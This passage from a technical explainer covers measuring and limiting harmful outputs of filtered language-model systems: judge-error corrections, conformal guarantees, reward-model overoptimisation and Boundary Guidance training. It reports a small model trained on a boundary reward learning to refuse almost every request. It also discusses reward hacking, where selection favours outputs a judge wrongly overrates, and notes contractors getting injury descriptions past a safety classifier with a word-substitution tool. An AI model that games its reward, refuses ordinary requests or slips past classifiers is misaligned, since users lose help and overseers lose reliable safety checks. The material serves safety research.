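The same correction doesn't apply to a system that returns the best of several accepted outputs, because the judge may pick bad ones more or less often than a random choice would. The rank-based estimator for best-of-n can be used instead, with each output's quality replaced by 1 if the output is bad and 0 if it is good.

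### What two or three failures can show

The weights in the story experiment ranged from 1 to 100 and added up to roughly 100,000, the number of prompts. If the test set had contained one more accepted injury, from a prompt with a weight of 100, the last classifier's estimate would have risen from 2.2 to about 102 failures per 100,000.

The 95% intervals do not account for this. They come from the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, and a resample can contain only failures already in the data. Ziegler and colleagues thought the true uncertainty was probably larger, because they had found so few failures that they had likely missed some with high weights.

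Even without weights, finding no failures in a small sample only weakly limits the true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/N, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. A developer who checks 300 accepted answers and finds none harmful can rule out a failure rate above about 1% at that confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without a failure.

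The limit rises to 6.3/N after two failures and 7.8/N after three. The classifiers that accepted two of the 2,447 injuries had an observed false negative rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.26%. For the classifier that accepted three, the limit is 0.32%. The experiment therefore can't show which classifier is best on ordinary prompts.

The 3/N rule works only when every trial counts equally, so it does not apply to the weighted estimate. A developer can avoid the weights by running the finished system on N new prompts and labelling its outputs. But each new threshold then needs new labels, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used one labelled test set to compare four classifiers at 20 thresholds each.

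### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The result depends on only two failures, so a single wrong label matters. Four passages labelled as injuries got past at least one of the story classifiers, but the researchers considered only one of them clearly an injury. In another, someone tells a character that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk. Missed injuries could matter more. If the labellers had overlooked one injury in every 10,000 accepted passages, the true number of failures would be about nine instead of two.

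Model judges are cheaper than people and usually make more mistakes, but a developer can measure those mistakes on a smaller set of outputs that people have also labelled. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge marks as bad, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it marks as good. If the true failure rate is θ, the share that the judge marks as bad is

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

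Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same formula works for accuracy, with "correct" in place of "bad". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above 75%. For example, a model that is 50% accurate appears to be 60% accurate, and one that is 90% accurate appears to be 84% accurate. The formula recovers the true figures if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

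The judge's error rates are usually not known exactly, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their cases, about 200 human-labelled responses are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but the corrected accuracy in that case is zero, so the interval can only extend upward. If the same judge marked half of all responses as correct, an interval that narrow would need roughly 900 labels by their variance formula, split equally between correct and incorrect responses.

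The correction also magnifies noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the estimator's variance grows as 1/J², where J is the denominator of the formula. The judge above has J = 0.6, which makes the variance 2.8 times as large as with a perfect judge (J = 1). With J = 0.2, it is 25 times as large.

The correction is close to useless for rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that decides whether two review items are similar. In a calibration set, the classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar ones as similar, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. If it marks fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a new set as similar, the corrected rate is negative, and the researchers replace it with zero.

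If a judge with those error rates screened 100,000 outputs for a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000, it would mark about 3,200 outputs as bad, and only two or three of them would be. Three errors in 94 are also compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, a range far too wide to correct the count by subtracting the expected false alarms.

A better use for such a judge is to narrow down what people need to read. People can check the 3,200 marked outputs, and the developer can then estimate the rate of bad outputs by dividing the share of all outputs that people confirm as bad by the judge's sensitivity. False alarms add to the reading but do not distort this estimate.

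Both methods assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator can remain unbiased when the share of correct responses differs between the two sets, but a change in how well the judge recognises correct or incorrect responses biases it.

Filtering is likely to cause the second kind of change. The bad outputs that remain are those a classifier missed, and a judge may miss them too. Suppose 4% of accepted outputs are bad and the judge's specificity is 97%. If its sensitivity is 90% on unfiltered outputs but only 50% on accepted ones, calibrating it on unfiltered outputs gives a corrected failure rate of 2.2%, about half the true rate. Developers should therefore calibrate the judge on outputs that have passed the filter, even though finding enough bad ones takes more labelling.

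### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

So far the developer has picked a threshold and then measured the failure rate. With a conformal method, the developer first chooses a maximum failure rate α, and the method uses labelled calibration data to find a threshold that meets it. The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier leads to more refusals.

In the basic version, conformal risk control, the developer calculates the loss for each of *n* calibration prompts at every threshold. The loss could be the probability that the system's answer to the prompt is bad. The method then chooses the most lenient threshold for which

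(total loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the next prompt. If that prompt is like the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. With 99 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the total loss can be at most 4. A target of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration prompts, even if none of them produces a failure.

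The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The failure rate can violate this requirement, because a stricter threshold may remove a good output and leave a bad one, so that a larger share of the outputs that pass are bad. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) therefore assign each threshold the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

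Their system samples from the outputs that pass, as a resampling filter does, but it always gives the fallback some weight. With 20 drafts per prompt and a fallback weight of 0.1, the loss for a prompt is

0.9 × (share of drafts that pass and are bad) / (0.1 + 0.9 × share of drafts that pass)

If ten drafts pass and one of them is bad, the loss is 8% and the system uses the fallback 18% of the time. If only the bad draft passes, the loss is 31% and the system uses the fallback 69% of the time. The system therefore uses the fallback more often on hard prompts. Averaging these losses counts each prompt once, so it doesn't underweight hard prompts as a pooled sample does.

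Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 maths problems. On the biographies, it met every factuality target they tried. They also compared it with an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer. On the maths problems, deletion often left solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above, whereas when the new method answered, its solutions became more complete as the target rose. On the biographies, the deletion method had the higher average score when refusals were included, because the model judge scored a heavily edited answer above a refusal.

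The guarantee covers only errors that GPT-5.4 can detect, because GPT-5.4 supplied the factuality labels. The method also counts the fallback as factual, so if the system meets a 5% error target by using the fallback half the time, up to 10% of its actual answers can be false.

### How much must a system refuse?

A target that applies only to the answers users receive avoids the second weakness, but it can force a system to refuse often. Let μ be the failure rate if the system never abstained, and *s* the share of prompts on which it abstains. At most *s* of the failures can be among the withheld answers, and at most α(1 − *s*) among the rest, so μ ≤ *s* + α(1 − *s*). Rearranging gives the minimum:

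*s* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this limit to test whether a target is realistic before any calibration. In one task, finding names in news text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24%, so it had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 42% had to abstain on at least 35.6% for the same target.

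For the ibuprofen question, a system with one draft and a 5% limit on harmful answers must refuse at least 37% of the time. Drawing more drafts reduces μ, the rate of harmful answers before any refusals. With four drafts and a perfect harm filter, μ is 2.6%, so the system could meet the 5% limit without refusing.

### An average or a probability

Conformal risk control keeps the failure rate below α on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so a developer with an unlucky set can still exceed α. A stronger guarantee also limits the chance of this. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters out false claims made by models that read images, chooses the least strict threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the rate of false claims meets the target.

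It uses Hoeffding's bound, which adds a margin to the observed rate of bad outputs. In Kotte's version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)), where δ is the permitted chance of error and *n* is the number of accepted outputs. With 1,000 accepted outputs and δ = 0.1, the margin is 3.9 points, so meeting a 5% target requires an observed rate of at most 1.1%.

The margin in Hoeffding's bound doesn't shrink when failures are rare, so the bound is a poor choice for strict limits. Certifying a rate of 0.1% would take about 1.5 million outputs with no failures, while a direct count needs about 2,300 at the same confidence. Bounds that adapt to the data do better. In Kotte's tests on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 at strict targets, while two adaptive bounds certified 72 and 80.

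Trying many thresholds weakens these guarantees, because one threshold may look safe by chance. *IntroConformal* calculates that testing each threshold separately at a 10% target guarantees only a 17% limit across all thresholds at once. Kotte avoids the problem by testing thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stopping at the first that fails.

### Guarantees for batches and candidate sets

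Someone who collects good outputs for training does not need an answer to every prompt. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad outputs among those selected from a batch. Their method gives each new output a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If there are 999 calibration outputs and four bad ones score at least as high as the new output, its p-value is 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of the batch's *m* p-values is at most α*k*/*m*, and selects the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values. With 100 new outputs and α = 0.1, it selects at least 20 if the 20th smallest p-value is 0.02 or less.

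The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps sampling until its set of candidates is likely enough to contain at least one acceptable response. This guarantee suits a doctor who can compare several draft reports, but not a user who receives one answer about ibuprofen and has no way to check it.

### Guarantees for two properties

When a system applies two filters, the error limit guaranteed for each one separately may not hold. Suppose a factuality filter accepts 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false, so it meets a 5% limit. A harm filter then rejects half of the 950 true answers and none of the false ones. Now 50 of the remaining 525 answers are false, or about 9.5%.

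Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a simulation in *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection*. They selected items that had to satisfy two conditions and set a 30% limit on the false discovery rate. Selecting separately for each condition and keeping the items that passed both gave a rate of 37.7%. Their method, which tests the combined condition directly, gave 28.7%.

A developer can apply this idea to joint selection by labelling a calibration output as bad if it is false or harmful, and calibrating both filters together. This gives one guaranteed rate, in which a wrong launch date and a missing warning count equally. Separate limits are more useful when one fault is more serious than the other, but the developer has to measure both rates on outputs that pass both filters. If at most 4% of these outputs are false and at most 1% are harmful, at most 5% have either fault.

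Choosing two thresholds also means testing many pairs. Learn Then Test, a general method for such problems, corrects for the number of combinations, which makes it conservative. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this conservatism by ordering the filters by priority and setting one threshold at a time. On a dataset of safety judgements, with three constraints, it kept each risk close to its target.

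However, the risks in Joshi and colleagues' formulas are the downsides of intervening. For example, a provider might allow the harm filter to refuse up to 5% of answers and a second filter to request a new draft for up to 10%. The method makes the harm filter as strict as the 5% limit allows, then makes the second filter as strict as the 10% limit allows. This protects users from too many refusals, but it does not limit how many harmful answers pass.

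### When calibration and deployment differ

All these guarantees assume that the calibration prompts and the prompts in use are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random samples from the same stream of requests satisfy this assumption. It fails if the system gains users who ask different questions, developers update the model or change its temperature, or users reword their requests after a refusal.

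Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold as results arrive also missed it in 14 of 16, at every adjustment speed tested. A monitor that received feedback on whether each output was correct certified none of the 16, which avoids a false assurance, but few deployed systems get such complete feedback.

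Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average failure rate over all prompts. A system can meet a 5% limit with no failures on 90% of prompts and a 50% failure rate on the other 10%. If that 10% are questions about medicines, a developer should calibrate on them separately, with enough labelled examples to support the limit.

The failure rate on ordinary prompts is also not an upper bound on the rate under deliberate attack. Contractors using a word-substitution tool needed only 26 minutes on average to get a description of an injury past the story classifier with the lowest estimated failure rate.

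## What happens when selection is made stronger or trained into the model?

Drawing more outputs improves the result until the system starts to find the outputs that its judge scores wrongly. Suppose that once in every 1,000 draws, the model in the ibuprofen example writes a sixth answer, F, in place of the vague answer, E. F is worthless, with a quality of 0, but the judge scores it above A because it is full of reassuring phrases. Without filters, best-of-n gives these results:

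| Draws | Chance of returning F | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 414 | 34% | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |

Quality peaks at 15 draws, and from 414 draws onward the system does worse than if it had returned its first draft. The judge's average score for the returned answer keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement. This is overoptimisation, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the quality it is meant to measure falls.

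Some errors reduce the benefit of selection without ever reversing it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as with F.

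### The best-of-n curve

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these. They then selected responses with a small reward model and scored them with the large one.

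The true score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the improvement over unselected outputs, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at 19 draws (2 nats), the improvement would be gone by about 8,100 draws (8 nats).

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger size did not make overoptimisation noticeably worse.

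### How much selection can the training data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed. The improvement from selection is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

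Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response is relevant to the prompt. The second term in the brackets comes from counting the relevant responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average only a share p of those are relevant. Once K exceeds that term, moving further from the base distribution cannot raise the limit.

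If there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in 1,000 is relevant, the second term is 6.4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with about 1,600 draws. Developers rarely know p, so the formula is more useful for seeing how the limit grows than for choosing a number of draws.

To test the rule, the researchers treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores and trained three smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and recorded the peak true score. A straight line in √(log M) fitted the peaks well for all three smaller models. For the smallest, it explained 99.2% of the variation, but a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that model barely distinguish the two.

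Either way, the returns to more data diminish quickly. If the √(log M) trend continued, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. They have not tested it with human preferences.

### Finding the point where quality turns down

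In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the level of selection beyond which true quality falls while the judge's score and the KL divergence keep rising. They distinguish four patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

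They also state a theorem that best-of-n can have at most one turning point. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too general. Suppose quality is 1 for the lowest-scoring half of outputs, 0 for the next 40%, 1 for the next 9.9% and 0 for the top 0.1%. The average quality of the selected output falls from 0.60 with one draw to 0.39 with three, rises to 0.95 with 45, and then falls again. There is a single peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, as most accounts of overoptimisation assume. Developers who are unsure whether their case fits this pattern should look at how quality changes over the whole range of n before relying on a method that searches for one peak.

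The paper's main remedy, soft best-of-n, makes the choice among the n drafts partly random, so a draft with a mistakenly high score may not be chosen. It picks draft i with probability proportional to e^{λsᵢ}, where sᵢ is the draft's score. With λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and with a very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If λ is 10 and two drafts differ by 0.1 in score, the method picks the higher-scoring one over the other 73% of the time.

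Khalaf and colleagues choose the strength of selection with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs that have both the judge's score and a true score, and finds where the average true score stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this happens when

Cov(true quality, judge's score) = 0

among the returned outputs. At that value of λ, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality. For ordinary best-of-n, the algorithm finds the number of draws directly, which would be 15 in the example with F.

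Another method, best-of-Poisson, needs only one setting. It draws one output plus a random number of others, where that number follows a Poisson distribution, and returns the highest-scoring output. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They treated the judge's score as true quality, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made higher scores mean lower quality. When this reversal applied to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n gave 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onward. The comparison favours soft best-of-n because only that method was tuned, and ordinary best-of-n would also have done better with fewer draws.

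The second test was more realistic. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise. They then selected from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimisation occurred, tuning λ kept selection at the strength where true quality peaked. Where selecting on the score lowered true quality at every strength, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using the score.

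HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger, more expensive judge. This works only for errors that appear in the sample and that the stronger judge does not share. In the ibuprofen example, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 answers would contain no copy of F, and the algorithm would then have no basis for limiting the number of draws.

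### Does best-of-n look better when judged by preference rate?

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n, provided the developer chooses n well. They measure results by preference rate instead of average true quality. They think that, because reward models learn from comparisons, the size of a true reward may mean little even when its ranking is meaningful.

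They measure the reward model's error in the same way. Let ε be the chance that the reward model and the truth disagree about which of two base outputs is better, with a disagreement about a tie counted as half. For any target distribution that the developer would like to match, the shortfall in the preference rate is at most a constant multiple of

n ε log(1/ε) + (the part of the target that n draws cannot reach)

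The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, including those that the reward model ranks wrongly. The second shrinks as n grows because more draws are more likely to include outputs that are common in the target but rare in the base distribution.

Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. The bound shows how the risk scales but is little help in estimating its size in practice. With ε = 1% and 16 draws, the first term is 0.74 before the unknown constant is applied, and a preference rate cannot exceed 1.

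Too many draws still cause overoptimisation, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n outputs and returns one at random from the top n/c. For large n, no output becomes more than about c times as likely as in a single draw. In the ibuprofen example with c = 5, the system returns F about 0.5% of the time and A otherwise, for an average quality of 0.90, compared with 0.33 for best-of-1,000.

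The variant in effect filters outputs by quality score and accepts a fixed share of them. The developer must still choose c, and with c = 1,000 the system would return only F. Sriraman and Block offer proofs but no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common where extra draws are not a concern.

### How much should a very bad output count?

Khalaf and colleagues agree with Sriraman and Block that best-of-n needs tuning and that too many draws do harm. They try to maximise different things, which determines how much a rare but terrible output matters, because a preference rate does not measure the size of each loss.

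Suppose F is dangerous and has a quality of −100. The preference rate over the base model still peaks at 88% with 17 draws, because F was already the worst answer. Average quality, however, peaks at two draws and falls to −0.80 at 17, compared with 0.49 for a single draft. A developer who chose the number of draws by preference rate would therefore make the system much worse on average.

The distinction between average reward and preference rate disappears when true quality can only be 0 or 1. Sriraman and Block mainly dispute the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues (2025) that best-of-n is not the best method for average reward. But both groups agree that tuned best-of-n is optimal for rewards of 0 or 1, which would include selecting for correct answers. The preference rate seems the better measure when a judge ranks acceptable answers by style or detail. If severe harms can pass the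 filter, developers also need an average that counts those harms at their full severity.

### When the judge prefers what the filter misses

A filter can make stronger selection safer by removing outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of answers like F and accepts everything else. The best number of accepted candidates to rank rises from 15 to 25, and the number at which selection becomes worse than returning the first accepted answer rises from 414 to about 4,100. But if the reassuring phrases that mislead the judge also mislead the filter, it accepts every answer like F, and the two numbers stay at 15 and 414.

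The filter also makes errors of its own, and the judge can select for them. Take the harm filter with a failure rate of 3.6% on the ibuprofen question. If the system collects several accepted answers and returns the judge's favourite, the failure rate depends on how the judge ranks the harmful answers that passed:

| Judge's ranking of the harmful answers that passed | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
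|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below every harmless answer | 3.6% | under 0.001% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Spread evenly among the harmless ones | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Spread evenly through the top half | 3.6% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Above every harmless answer | 3.6% | 13.5% | 44% | 90% |

As the number of candidates grows, the failure rate approaches the share of the highest-scoring answers that are harmful. The average relationship between quality and harm can therefore be misleading, because a judge may score harmless answers higher in most comparisons and still give its highest scores to a few harmful ones.

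The last row is an extreme case, but there is reason to expect some movement toward it, because a harmful answer that is careful, fluent and detailed may be more likely both to pass the classifier and to score well with the judge. To keep the failure rate at 3.6% with 16 candidates in the last row, the developer would need a filter strict enough that only 0.23% of accepted answers were harmful. Developers should therefore measure failures among the answers the system returns.

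### Limits for several rewards

If a system selects on several scores, how strongly it can safely select on one can depend on the others. In the example above, the safe strength of selection on the judge's score depends on whether the filter catches F. Testing each score separately would not reveal this dependence.

One way to prevent overoptimisation in training is to set a target for a score and stop rewarding the model for going beyond it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes such a method from Moskovitz and colleagues (2023). The developer first trains a model to maximise the reward without a KL penalty and uses a better judge to find the reward at which true quality peaks. A second training run then aims for that value. The weight on the reward is adjustable and can become negative, so training can also lower the score if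 it exceeds the target.

Moskovitz and colleagues used several rule-based rewards, whereas the 2025 paper applies the method to a single reward model. The example suggests that developers using several rewards should look for the targets together. A developer may be able to select harder on two reward models if their errors differ, but if they share their errors, neither protects against overoptimisation of the other.

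*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a related approach that maximises one main reward while requiring a minimum score on each of the others. A minimum for harmlessness prevents training from lowering measured harmlessness to raise quality, but training can still overoptimise the quality score or meet the minimum through errors in the harmlessness score.

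### The cost of rare combinations

Suppose a developer wants three independent properties, each of which holds for 10% of outputs. One output in 1,000 has all three, so the developer must draw 1,000 outputs on average to get one, and 16,000 to get 16 candidates for the judge.

A better selection rule can't always reduce the number of draws needed. Sriraman and Block prove that for some target distributions that make good outputs c times as likely as the base model does, any rule needs roughly c draws to approximate the target closely, even with a perfect reward model.

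Training can reduce the number of drafts needed per answer by making acceptable outputs more common. Suppose training takes as much computation as 10 million drafts and raises the acceptance rate from 1% to 20%. Each answer then takes 5 drafts on average instead of 100, so after about 105,000 answers, training has saved as much computation as it used. The filter should stay in place because the trained model can still write outputs that fail.

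### Fine-tuning on selected outputs

The simplest way to train selection into a model is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning outputs. Khalaf and colleagues cite several projects that do this to get the benefit of best-of-n from a single draft.

Repeating the process makes selection much stronger than the number of draws suggests. If a model perfectly imitates best-of-four, then taking the best of four of its outputs is equivalent to best-of-16 on the original model. Each further round multiplies the number by four, provided that the judge stays the same. In the ibuprofen example with F, this gives:

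| Rounds of best-of-four and fine-tuning | Equivalent draws from the original model | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.32 |

No round looks extreme, and the system never draws more than four outputs per prompt at a time. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the numbers would differ, but the errors can accumulate the same way. Developers can guard against this by checking quality with an independent judge after each round, or by training a new judge on comparisons of the latest model's outputs.

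### Reinforcement learning on a reward

Reinforcement learning also causes overoptimisation, although it follows a different curve. Gao and colleagues found that the true score was close to

R = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the base distribution than best-of-n did for the same change in true score, so a KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other. At the same score from the small reward model, the two methods had more similar true scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

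In these experiments, training with a KL penalty gave no better true score at a given KL divergence than training without one, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also leads to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits this kind of training when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for response length during training did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

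A combined reward gives the model several scores to exploit. When the scores are added or multiplied, an output can offset a lower harmlessness score with a quality score that is wrongly high, or the reverse. Training can then make such outputs common.

### Training a model to suit its filter

A model trained to pass a filter may produce outputs that only just pass. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this result is common. A classifier's predictions are least certain near its threshold, so the filter passes more harmful outputs and blocks more harmless ones.

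Suppose a classifier's score is the true probability that an output is unsafe, and the filter accepts anything below 0.5. If training rewards safety only by whether an output passes, outputs scoring 0.45 and 0.05 get the same reward for safety. If riskier answers also get a higher quality reward, training will push the model towards 0.45, where 45% of accepted outputs are unsafe. But if the reward keeps rising as the unsafe score falls, training pushes outputs away from the threshold. Ball and Haupt did not test how often training pushes outputs towards the threshold, because none of their models was trained only to pass the filter.

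Their theorem concerns the combined value of the generator and the filter. Let t be the unsafe score, and assume that as t rises, the value of showing an output never increases and the value of rejecting it never decreases. If the threshold is set where these two values are equal, the system's value is lowest for outputs that score exactly at the threshold. For example, suppose showing a safe output is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and rejecting any output is worth 0. An output with t = 0.05 is then worth 0.90 on average, one with t = 0.45 is worth 0.10, and any output above 0.5 is worth 0 because it is rejected.

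Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs for being far from the threshold on either side:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a reward model's score for usefulness. A clearly unsafe output gets the same bonus as a clearly safe one, because the filter can easily reject it. But in the example with fixed values, an obviously unsafe output is worth no more than a borderline one that the filter rejects. The bonus also makes the system more dependent on its filter, since without the filter the user would see the clearly unsafe outputs.

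Ball and Haupt trained four models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, including jailbreak attempts, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. The classifier was Llama Guard 2. GPT-4.1 rated the filtered systems for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3, and rejected outputs received the lowest rating on both. Each cell below gives helpfulness, then harmfulness:

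| Model | Before training | Usefulness reward only | Boundary Guidance | Boundary term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 |

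Boundary Guidance made all four systems less harmful, and helpfulness either improved or showed no significant change. It also moved the unsafe scores toward the extremes, as intended. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the 7B model's outputs scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

Boundary Guidance looks less favourable when compared with training on usefulness alone. For the two larger Qwen models, the usefulness reward alone produced most of the reduction in harmfulness, and Boundary Guidance made the 14B model significantly less helpful than that reward did. The boundary term helped most clearly with Gemma. The researchers did not rescale the usefulness score, and the boundary term adds at most 0.5, so the boundary term's influence depends on how much the usefulness score varies.

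The boundary term alone worked well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. A refusal is far from the threshold, so it gets nearly the full bonus without helping the user. Results also depended on the classifier. The 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when Ball and Haupt trained it with the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

Another variant used the prompt to decide which side of the threshold to reward. For unsafe prompts, the model got a higher reward for writing clearly unsafe answers, which the filter was meant to catch. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all four. The filter rejected 305 of the 14B model's answers, up from 33, but still missed some of the more explicit ones.

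The main result is less certain for three reasons. Ball and Haupt ran each training configuration only once. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the boundary term alone lowered the 7B model's harmfulness only from 0.19 to 0.16, a change that was not statistically significant. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge of the models trained on the boundary term, harmfulness still fell for all four models, but helpfulness fell for all but the largest.

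Boundary Guidance also relies on the classifier being right when it is confident. If the classifier confidently accepts some kind of harmful output, the method gives those outputs nearly the full bonus and may make them more common. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk and leave open what happens when the filter in use differs from the one used in training.
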